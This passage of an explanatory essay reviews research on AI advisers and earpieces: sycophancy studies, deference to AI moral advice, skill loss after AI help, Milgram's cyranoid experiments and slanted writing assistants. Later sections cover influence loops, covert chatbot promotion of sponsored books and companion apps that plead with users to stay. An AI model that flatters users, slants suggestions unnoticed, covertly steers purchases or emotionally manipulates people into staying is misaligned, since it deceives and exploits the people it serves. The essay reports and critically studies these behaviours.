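Users may like such exchanges partly because the AI agrees with them. Language models are known to agree with or flatter users excessively, a tendency called sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test, described in a 2025 preprint of the paper, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people recount a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

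The preprint also reports two experiments on how such agreement affects people. In the more realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that was set either to flatter them or not. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. An experiment with imagined conflicts produced larger effects in the same direction. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers as better, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again.

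People were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the flattery must have caused the gap. But both groups talked to an AI, so some of the gap may come from the blunter version persuading people to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, and many people who intend to apologize never do.

The flattering version mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A wearable could in principle do better, because it might have heard the quarrel itself instead of one side's account. But it would still have to tell its wearer when they had behaved badly, and a company that wants repeat customers has a reason to avoid that.

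People flatter each other too, and a forum known for blunt verdicts may not be typical of human advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) set up a fairer comparison in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered in a £97 lottery had to decide how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest didn't discuss it. The AI was still more sycophantic, affirming what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Human advisers hardly ever challenged anyone either.

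Participants also found the AI more trustworthy and more convincing, but it made no clear difference to how much they donated. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect. Its results are compatible with AI advice having cut donations by as much as £10.

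When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the person it was talking to. An adviser that adapts this way doesn't impose its own values on people, but it also won't catch many of their mistakes.

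### Moral advice, with and without reasons

Advice that takes a side can change people's moral judgements. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, someone agrees to sell their uncle a laptop for $200, then learns it would fetch $300 online. For each of six dilemmas, the 189 participants in the first study read four sentences of advice favouring either the generous or the selfish option. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD, though participants considered the philosopher more reliable.

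In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI about problems of their choice, which gave them a chance to learn how good its advice was. Half got useful answers and half got nonsense. One person who asked about lazy teammates got a recommendation for daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Everyone then received sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma they had already answered. The advice shifted people's judgements in both groups, with no detectable difference between the groups.

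That is surprising given the research on algorithm aversion, in which people stopped using a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. One explanation is that people judged the latest answer by itself. On a scale from −50 to 50, their average rating of the bad adviser rose from −33 to about 1 after a single decent reply. If wearers behave the same way, hearing ridiculous advice a few times in the morning won't make them wary of plausible advice in the afternoon.

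In the third study, the AI gave good reasons for its recommendation, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, and absurd ones seemed to weaken the advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, also found that people followed advice as readily without reasons as with them. This held for a moral adviser as well as a chatbot. They suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma.

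Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one answer at a time, accepting whatever seems good enough. People do notice a patently bad argument, which limits their deference. But this gives little protection against short advice, such as a whispered "tell her", because it comes with no reasons to judge.

The results also fit a more charitable interpretation. Most adults already know why they should keep a promise to an uncle, and a recommendation without reasons may be enough to remind them. In that case, they are weighing their own reasons. Remarks from participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), another experiment on moral decisions, suggest that people respond differently to AI advice. One accepted that the AI knew more about moral questions than they did. Another wondered about the AI's opposite answer, reread the question and decided that their own answer was "the more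 moral and appropriate one".

The advice may still have been good. Landes and colleagues cite research in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more thoughtful and more correct than an expert's. But they worry that someone who adopts a good conclusion without understanding it will be no better at handling the next dilemma.

### Ability after the help is gone

The best evidence that AI help can leave people less able on their own comes from school mathematics. In a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) let one group use GPT-4 freely while practising. That group scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. Another group practised with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full answers, and largely avoided this loss.

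Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary study. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but at the time it was much harder to use a chatbot for problems that required manipulating a graph on the screen. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

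Over the next eleven quarters, relative study time on word problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students. It showed no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who are less free to use chatbots unsupervised. On a separate placement test, students also began to answer word problems faster, but only when unsupervised. If they had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

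The placement test also measured what students still knew. On randomly chosen questions under supervision, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have answered 60% of the word problems correctly, this drop would leave them at about 53%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students looked up the answers.

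It is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of this. But Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and they measured study time and retained knowledge in different groups of students. Their estimate of lost knowledge is also imprecise, since the data fit a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2% to 44%. Bastani's trial is firmer evidence of cause and effect, and the platform data make it plausible that something similar has happened on a large scale.

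A study of experienced doctors suggests that they, like students, may perform worse without AI after getting used to it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. They may have become used to waiting for the highlight. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also have contributed.

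Help from software can also leave people more capable. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis that found moderate to large learning gains from tutoring programs, which predate chatbots and make students do the work. Software may also improve people's judgment about the world. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, short exchanges with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded significantly two months later. Much the same kind of conversation drew some of the Claude users described earlier into conspiracy theories, so the effect depends heavily on the AI's aim.

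### From mathematics to apologies

The students seem to have lost ground because they skipped the practice. A wearer who hears a whispered line before trying to think of one also skips practice. With an angry friend, for example, the wearer doesn't have to imagine how the friend feels, discard the first reply that comes to mind and find a better one.

The loss could be smaller for social skills than for algebra. Most adults have practiced conversation for decades and would keep practicing whenever the device was off. People also learn to talk partly by copying. The answer to one algebra problem doesn't help with the next, but someone who has heard "I understand the constraints, so what would get us to eighty-seven?" can use a similar sentence in a later negotiation without help. Months of whispered examples might be good training for someone who finds conversation difficult.

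In other ways the risk could be greater, because a decline in social skill may be harder to notice. An exam shows students that they have stopped learning, but people who have become worse at calming arguments may conclude that others have become more difficult. The colonoscopy result is also a warning because those doctors already had the skill. If it was their attention that declined, a wearer used to waiting for a cue might miss a friend's hurt expression on the first evening without the device, even if they once read faces well.

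A direct test of whether constant advice weakens social judgement would give a randomly chosen half of a group an AI adviser for several months, then take it away and have independent observers watch how everyone handles a real disagreement. The advice trials measured what people did, felt or intended after advice, and the mathematics studies measured unaided ability at a different kind of task. Until a study measures unaided social judgement after long use of an adviser, the claim rests on an analogy with mathematics and medicine. The analogy is reasonable for a device that supplies finished sentences, but much weaker for one that asks its wearer what they think the other person is feeling.

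## When people speak words supplied by a machine

A device that supplies finished sentences affects both the wearer and the people who hear them. In the salary meeting, the earpiece could supply anything from a single fact to the whole reply, and the more it supplies, the less the employee has to work out.

| Help from the earpiece | Example | What the employee still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
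| Reminder of a fact | "Rival pays eighty-seven" | Whether the fact helps, and how to use it |
| Suggested point | "Mention the rival" | Whether to raise it, and in what words |
| Suggested sentence | "What would get us to eighty-seven?" | Whether the line fits, and whether to change it |
| Sentence repeated verbatim | The same line, spoken as heard | Possibly nothing |

Even a reminder of the rival's pay shapes the conversation, because the software could have mentioned the rival's long hours instead. If the software suggests a point, it chooses the argument, and if it suggests a sentence, it also chooses the tone and the figure.

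The table shows how much the machine contributed, but the employee is a mouthpiece only if they voice that contribution as their own without having assessed it. This can happen with a single fact, as when an employee announces that a rival pays $87,000 with no idea where the figure came from. An employee who repeats the machine's full line word for word is not a mouthpiece if they first decided that $87,000 is what they want.

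The employee is responsible to the manager for the words in every row. If they repeat "I accept", they have accepted. If they repeat "I have another offer at ninety" and there is no other offer, they have lied, even though software wrote the lie. They could have caught that lie, since they know what offers they have, but a false claim about the market rate would be much harder to catch.

### People who voiced someone else's words

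In November 1977, the psychologist Stanley Milgram began fitting people with earpieces and having them repeat whatever someone in another room said. He was already famous for experiments in which people obeyed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks. Milgram called the combination of speaker and hidden source a cyranoid, after Cyrano de Bergerac, the poet in Edmond Rostand's play who supplies a handsome rival with words of love. He died in 1984 without publishing the work. Corti (2015) reconstructed it from his archive in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*.

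Practised speakers can repeat unfamiliar speech about a quarter of a second after hearing it. According to Corti, the brain can process the sounds of words separately from their meaning, which leaves the speaker free to attend to gestures and facial expressions. So a person can deliver a sentence convincingly without thinking about what it means.

In one of Milgram's pilot studies, 20 adults each talked with one of four people who were repeating Milgram's words. Afterwards, none agreed with a statement that their partner had been repeating radio messages. In another, panels of teachers interviewed boys aged 11 and 12 to judge their intelligence, and Milgram supplied some of the answers. No teacher worked out what was happening, though one noticed an earpiece and took it for a hearing aid. Yet when Milgram, a professor of psychology, supplied answers for one boy, the boy's estimated level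 in social studies rose only from ninth grade to tenth. Milgram complained that the teachers' questions were suited to a child and gave him little chance to show what he knew.

These were informal pilots, and the first had no comparison group. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method*, ran more careful versions. In their first experiment, 40 adults each talked for ten minutes with a 26-year-old man. He spoke for himself with half of them and repeated the words of a woman in another room with the other half. Nobody thought he was repeating radio messages. He was believed to be voicing his own thoughts by 19 of the 20 people he spoke to for himself, and by 17 of the 20 who heard the woman's words.

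In the second experiment, 72 adults formed panels to interview either a 12-year-old boy or a 37-year-old professor, each of whom sometimes spoke for himself and sometimes repeated the other's words. Two of the 36 people who heard supplied words thought the speaker was repeating radio messages, as did two of the 36 who heard a person speaking for himself. The panels therefore showed no ability to tell the difference.

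The panels judged the words by who seemed to be saying them. The boy's answers were about equally sophisticated whether he or the professor spoke them, but listeners mostly described the speaker as intelligent when it was the boy and unintelligent when it was the man. The professor also said less through the boy, averaging 17 words a turn compared with 72 in his own body. One listener who heard the professor's words from the boy "wasn't certain if he actually knew what they meant".

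### When the source was a chatbot

The same researchers then replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an echoborg. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) describes three experiments that compared a chatbot's replies on a screen with its replies spoken by a person face to face.

| What the researchers told listeners | What they counted | Replies on a screen | Replies from a person |
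|---|---|---|---|
| One of two partners is a chatbot | Correctly identified the human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| The partner is voicing a chatbot or imitating one | Thought it was an imitation | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| The partner is another participant | Said they had talked to a computer | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

The last row is closest to the salary meeting, since a manager has no reason to expect a machine. But 15 of the 20 listeners who met a person suspected that the person was acting or giving scripted answers. The chatbots of the time conversed badly, and replies took about four to six seconds on average in the conversations that the researchers timed. People noticed that something was wrong and attributed it to the speaker, and some guessed that the study was about shyness or disabilities such as autism. The listeners who met a person were also less comfortable than people who read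 the replies on a screen, rating their comfort at 3.4 out of 10 instead of 5.5.

A wearer who repeats a clumsy line from the machine may therefore get the blame for it. Today's language models make far fewer of the mistakes that made those conversations odd, so a manager in 2026 would have less to notice, although the pause before each line could still seem strange.

None of these experiments shows that people will repeat an AI companion's words of their own accord. The speakers worked with the researchers, had practised the technique and had instructions to say what they heard. If one of them had improved a line or refused to say it, the experiment would have failed. They also had nothing to lose, whereas the employee has to live on the salary. Milgram compared the method to his obedience studies, except that the speaker is told what to say rather than what to do. The results are good evidence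 about listeners, who would probably not detect a wearer repeating everything, but they provide almost no evidence about how many wearers would do it.

### Suggested replies

Better evidence about what people choose to say comes from writing, where researchers can offer wording and see who uses it. Many messaging apps offer smart replies, short ready-made answers that users can send with a tap. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 219 pairs of people discussed a policy issue by text. The researchers randomly assigned each person, independently of their partner, to have access to Google's smart replies or not, and nobody knew whether their partner had them.

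Smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages, and people who had access to them sent about 10% more messages per minute. When someone used more smart replies, their partner felt closer to them and rated them as more cooperative. The random assignment suggests that the replies caused this, and they tend to be warmer than ordinary conversation. But the analysis excluded six pairs who had mostly clicked on smart replies, and these were the people in the study who came closest to speaking only in the machine's words.

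People also rated their partners as less cooperative and less likeable the more they suspected them of using smart replies, whether or not the suspicion was correct. They guessed poorly, and the correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22. This part of the study had no random assignment, so people who disliked their partner may have been quicker to suspect a machine. Still, it suggests that a wearer might keep quiet about an earpiece because the supplied words may help as long as nobody suspects where they came from.

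A second experiment with 291 pairs varied the tone of the suggestions. Conversations were more negative when the suggestions were negative, but the difference almost vanished when Hohenstein and colleagues excluded the smart replies and analyzed only the messages people wrote themselves. In the first experiment, however, people whose partners used more smart replies became more positive even in their own messages. It is therefore unclear how much the tone of a machine's suggestions affects what people write without them.

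### Writing assistants with an opinion

A suggested reply such as "Sounds good!" commits the sender to very little. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested suggestions that took a side. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

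People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue its side in a given sentence. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. A quarter of them accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of the post. People who hurried were more affected, but those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences were affected too.

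Their stated opinions also changed. In a survey after the task, 35% of people who had written alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction, so merely having help can't explain the result. But the survey came minutes after the writing, and many people have no firm view on the subject, so the shift may not have lasted.

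Most people did not notice the slant. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed.

Jakesch and colleagues suggest that writing the words may itself have changed people's minds, because people partly infer their beliefs from what they say. If so, an employee who repeats "I'm really looking for room to grow" might leave the meeting believing it.

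A follow-up by some of the same researchers, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, suggests that this is not the whole explanation. People answered survey questions on issues such as the death penalty, and some of them saw a slanted autocomplete suggestion. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, the attitudes of those who saw it moved towards the AI's position even if they used none of its text, so reading the suggestion was apparently enough. The researchers also warned people about the bias, before or after the task, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped".

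Changing one's mind after reading an argument is often reasonable, and some of these people may have come across a point they had never considered. The worry is that they heard only one side, and that most thought it was balanced and did not realise their view had moved. An earpiece might influence its wearer in the same way, even if the wearer rejects every line it suggests.

To see how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking, and also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The suggestions typically appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had finished working out what to say. The writer then stopped searching for ideas and started judging the one on the screen, mostly by whether they agreed with it. Topics that came up in the suggestions were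 much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly.

The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text. In a sense they were right, since someone who agrees with an idea before using it has assessed it at least a little. But they assessed only the ideas they were shown, and never found out what they would have come up with on their own. The same could happen to an employee who hears "what would get us to eighty-seven?", agrees with it and never thinks about Fridays off. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of agreement is enough for autonomy.

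*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, cites earlier research in which longer suggestions seemed to affect people's expressed opinions more. If the same is true of speech, a prototype such as LlamaPIE, which whispers one to three words, should sway its wearer less than a device that dictates whole sentences, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Borrowed words and borrowed judgements

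People may also pick up a machine's vocabulary when no device is prompting them. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2024) examined transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words that ChatGPT tends to use, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than earlier trends would predict.

Many academics write out their talks, perhaps with a chatbot's help, so a spoken "delve" could come from a script. Conversation is a better test. Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek (2025) looked at 22 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology. They found a moderate rise in words associated with AI but no consistent change in similar words not associated with it, which makes a general drift in vocabulary a less likely explanation. But neither team observed who had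 used a chatbot. Words also go in and out of fashion, and someone who has never used ChatGPT can pick up "delve" from a colleague.

We can't tell from a person's use of "delve" whether they have adopted a machine's opinions. People can also adopt a machine's judgement without its words, as participants in the autocomplete study did when they ignored the suggested text but moved towards its position. Counts of fashionable words are therefore a poor measure of how many people have become mouthpieces for a machine, because the counts could rise while everyone still thinks for themselves, or stay flat while opinions converge.

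Using a machine's words is harder to separate from accepting its judgement when a word itself expresses a judgement. If Claude calls a user's partner "toxic", as it did in some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, a user who repeats the word in the next argument has also adopted Claude's judgement of the partner. Likewise, an employee who follows a prompt from an earpiece and calls an $83,000 offer a "lowball" has accepted a claim about the manager's motives.

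AI suggestions can also make people's writing more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States, in which AI suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style. In another experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that readers judged short stories to be better when the writers had received AI-generated ideas, but the stories were also more similar to each other. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it made the stories as a whole less varied.

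Spoken advice could have the same effect. The line about $87,000 works partly because it sounds like a thoughtful person looking for a compromise. If every employee opens with it, managers will come to recognise it and will no longer learn anything from it about the employee. The loss would be greater for condolences and apologies, which matter partly because somebody took the trouble to find the words. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, concludes that people dislike messages they believe to be AI-written less because of the AI than because they sense that the sender has handed off the effort.

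### Speechwriters, interpreters, lawyers and prayer books

People spoke other people's words long before chatbots existed. Milgram thought of diplomats who speak for governments and television hosts who read a ghostwriter's lines. If speaking supplied words were objectionable in itself, it would be objectionable when diplomats and hosts do it too.

A president who argues over a speechwriter's draft, cuts a paragraph and defends the speech at the next press conference has assessed the words and takes responsibility for them. A president who first sees the speech on the teleprompter is a mouthpiece in the same sense as the employee. Interpreters repeat judgements without endorsing them, but they do not present the judgements as their own, and everyone in the room knows whose they are.

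A witness who uses their lawyer's exact words to decline to answer a question may not fully understand them. Deferring to the lawyer in this way is usually sensible, because the lawyer has professional duties to the client and can be disciplined for neglecting them, and the client can ask beforehand what effect the words will have.

Prayer books are the most awkward case for critics of the earpiece. Millions of people recite the same text, often starting before they are old enough to understand it, and many believers hold that saying the words is how a person comes to mean them. Jakesch and colleagues worry about a similar effect. But a prayer book is public and stays the same from week to week. Worshippers can read ahead, compare interpretations and keep silent at a line they don't believe.

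An earpiece differs from these precedents most obviously in its secrecy. The manager can't allow for a source they don't know about. Secrecy matters less in a negotiation than in an apology, since an employee who had rehearsed with a friend would have no duty to say so. Disclosure also has drawbacks. In an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016), people made less effort to clear up misunderstandings when they knew that their partner's words came from a chatbot. But a wearer who discloses the device may receive less of the blame if the conversation goes badly. Hohenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which people whose conversation had gone badly assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have put on their partner.

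Whether the employee is a mouthpiece depends more on speed. A speaker usually has time to read a speechwriter's draft, but a whispered line arrives while the other person is already waiting. If the AI companion suggested the same line the evening before, it would be much more like a speechwriter, because the employee could look up salaries, think about Fridays and decide whether $87,000 was the right figure.

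A popular language model can repeat one mistake or slant to everybody who uses it. A bad speechwriter spoils only one politician's speeches, and another politician's writer will make different mistakes. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a single biased model could sway a whole population. The writing assistant that praised social media raised agreement by ten percentage points. If an AI companion with ten million wearers raised agreement by just one point, it would still change 100,000 people's answers. A prayer book reaches as many people, but they can all see that they are reading the same page. Wearers hear private suggestions worded for their own situations, so they would have trouble noticing that these all lean the same way.

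Finally, the supplier of the words may want something that the speaker does not. Some human advisers do too, but a politician can question a speechwriter about a suspicious line and hire a different speechwriter. The wearer has only the line itself to go on, and the writing experiments suggest that people are bad at spotting a slant, especially one they agree with. The slant may be unintended, because a language model can pick up opinions from its training text. If an employee repeats a slanted line to a manager, the manager will take it as the employee's honest opinion and have no reason to discount it.

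## How an adviser could learn to steer its wearer

An adviser with a sponsor could try a slanted line on its wearer, measure the reaction and adjust the next line, rather than repeat the same one to everybody. This cycle is called an influence loop here. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) explains the idea with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with holding a system at a chosen target.

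### From a thermostat to a shoe shop

A control system has an objective, a sensor, a controller and something to control. In a heated house, the objective might be 20 degrees, the sensor is a thermometer and the controller is a thermostat. The thermostat repeatedly compares the measured temperature with the target and switches the heater on or off. It needs no other information about the house. If someone opens a window, the reading falls and the heater runs for longer.

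In Rosenberg's model, a person takes the place of the house, and a sponsor can set the objective. One example in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) is getting someone to enter a particular shop and buy a particular product. Suppose a shoe company has paid to promote its $140 running shoes, and someone wearing an earpiece is looking at a cheaper pair.

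1. Influence: the earpiece whispers, "The blue pair has better cushioning."
2. Detect the reaction: the microphone picks up the wearer telling a friend that the blue pair costs too much. Glasses might also record where the wearer looked, and a watch might record a change in pulse.
3. Adjust: the software drops cushioning and tries "They last twice as long."
4. Repeat: the wearer picks up the shoes, so the next whisper is about durability again. The software also records whether they buy the shoes, for use on the next shopping trip.

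A good shop assistant does much the same. Rosenberg replies that buyer and seller are far less equal when the seller is an AI, and lists seven asymmetries.

| Asymmetry | The AI's possible advantage |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | It has data on the wearer's interests, background and views, and the wearer knows nothing comparable about it |
| Emotional | It can estimate the wearer's mood, while any emotion in its own voice is artificial |
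| Continuity | It can keep a record of what has worked on the wearer, while appearing as a different character each time |
| Information | It can cite far more facts than the wearer could check during a conversation |
| Strategic | Its developers can train it in sales, negotiation and psychology |
| Intelligence | It may reason and plan better than the wearer |
| Authority | A wearer who believes it is cleverer may defer to it |

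Continuity seems the most distinctive of these advantages, because the adviser stays with its wearer at work and at parties, which a shop assistant does not do. Sales training and product knowledge are less new, since shop assistants also have sales training and know more about shoes than most customers. The emotional advantage depends on mood readings that are often wrong.

In Rosenberg's most elaborate example, glasses add a simulated couple to the next table in a café. The couple discuss their new car. If the wearer seems more attentive when the engine is mentioned, the couple move on to the car's performance. The wearer thinks they are overhearing strangers and doesn't know that their own reactions are shaping the conversation.

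### How fast it could learn

The designer of a thermostat already knows that heating a house makes it warmer. An adviser's software would have to find out which words make people buy shoes, and random variation makes this slow. Suppose wearers accept a suggestion 10% of the time with one wording and 14% of the time with another. The number of trials of each wording needed to tell them apart is roughly

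n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 7.84 reflects the usual standards in research, which are a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2104 ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,030 trials of each wording. A single wearer who heard 20 prompts a day would need 103 days to supply the 2,060 trials, even if every prompt tested these two wordings. With 10,000 wearers, the company would have them in about 15 minutes.

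A company can learn from pooled data what works best on average, whereas Rosenberg expects systems to learn what works on each person. That takes longer, but it need not take 103 days, because a company doesn't need a researcher's level of certainty. If it chose whichever wording was ahead after 100 trials of each, which takes ten days, it would pick the better one about 80% of the time. Large differences also take less time to detect. If a wearer accepts 10% of suggestions that cite facts and 30% of those that mention friends, 59 trials of each are enough, which takes six days.

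### Personal data and persuasive facts

The more people differ in what persuades them, the more a company would gain from learning about each wearer separately. The largest study so far suggests that the gain is small, at least in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Giving the models information about the person, such as their current opinion and the reasons for it, or their age and party, increased the average shift in opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. No method of personalisation added more than one point.

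The content of the arguments mattered more. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points, while models instructed to provide facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people were responding to arguments that sounded well supported but were not always good. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained a month later.

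Hackenburg and colleagues also built something close to an influence loop. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. During new conversations, the system generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasiveness of open-source models by 2.3 points, about five times the effect of personalisation, but the average gain for commercial models was 0.6 points. The system learned from people's stated opinions and needed no data on their pulse or tone of voice.

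The best-known evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive is now weaker than it first appeared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent without these facts, GPT-4 with them raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81%. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 22%, which could be chance.

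The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The best estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by 49%, but the data fit anything from a slight reduction to more than a doubling.

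Tailoring can also backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project, as experts recommended. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. It was less persuasive when it tailored its explanations to the person's work or hobbies, or when it used praise and emojis. When it did both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version, which did neither. The tailoring was clumsy because the assistant announced that it would base its explanations on the person's background, which a covert adviser would not do. In all four versions, most people who had approved the money rejected it after talking to the assistant.

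Of the items on Rosenberg's list, information therefore has better support than familiarity. But these experiments gave the AI only a few facts about each person. A companion that had heard its wearer's arguments for a year would have far more, which might make it more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could shift attitudes with messages matched to traits such as personality and moral values. In the UK trial of personal advice, background information also made people slightly more likely to follow the chatbot's advice. Nobody appears to have tested how persuasive an AI is when it can draw on months of a person's conversations.

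### Sponsored books

People may be easier to persuade about a purchase than about politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a real catalogue. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so people who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

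| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

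The detection score is the share of the books each person named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across everyone, with people who noticed no promotion counted as zero. Only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books openly but without labels. Adding the warning and labels lowered the share of people who picked a sponsored book by about six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the promotion reduced sponsored picks more, since a chatbot that has to be subtle can't push as hard.

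This experiment is the closest to the shoe shop, and the effect is large. But the stakes were low, since about two thirds of people took a dollar when the researchers offered it in place of the book they had chosen. Someone spending $140 of their own money might resist more. When people learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. That is roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book, and most of the others apparently didn't mind the sponsorship.

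The chatbot relied only on written instructions and ordinary conversation. It did not read moods or learn from one shopper to the next. A company could therefore steer its customers effectively without a full influence loop, although a loop might increase the effect.

### Companions that delay goodbyes

A company can also profit by keeping people in conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. GPT-4o played the user 200 times on each of six apps, chatting for four exchanges before saying it was leaving. Five apps, including Replika and Character.ai, responded with an emotional appeal in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% to 59%. Some replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, while others implied that leaving would hurt the companion. The sixth, a wellness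 app called Flourish, never made such an appeal.

De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each adult to a group, which determined how the companion replied to the goodbye.

| Type of reply | Average time people stayed | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
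| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The last reply worked by making people curious. Several of the others made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain any of the effects. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite.

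In another experiment, such replies made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. A company that measured success by the length of each chat would keep these replies, but one that measured how many customers were still using the app after a year might remove them.

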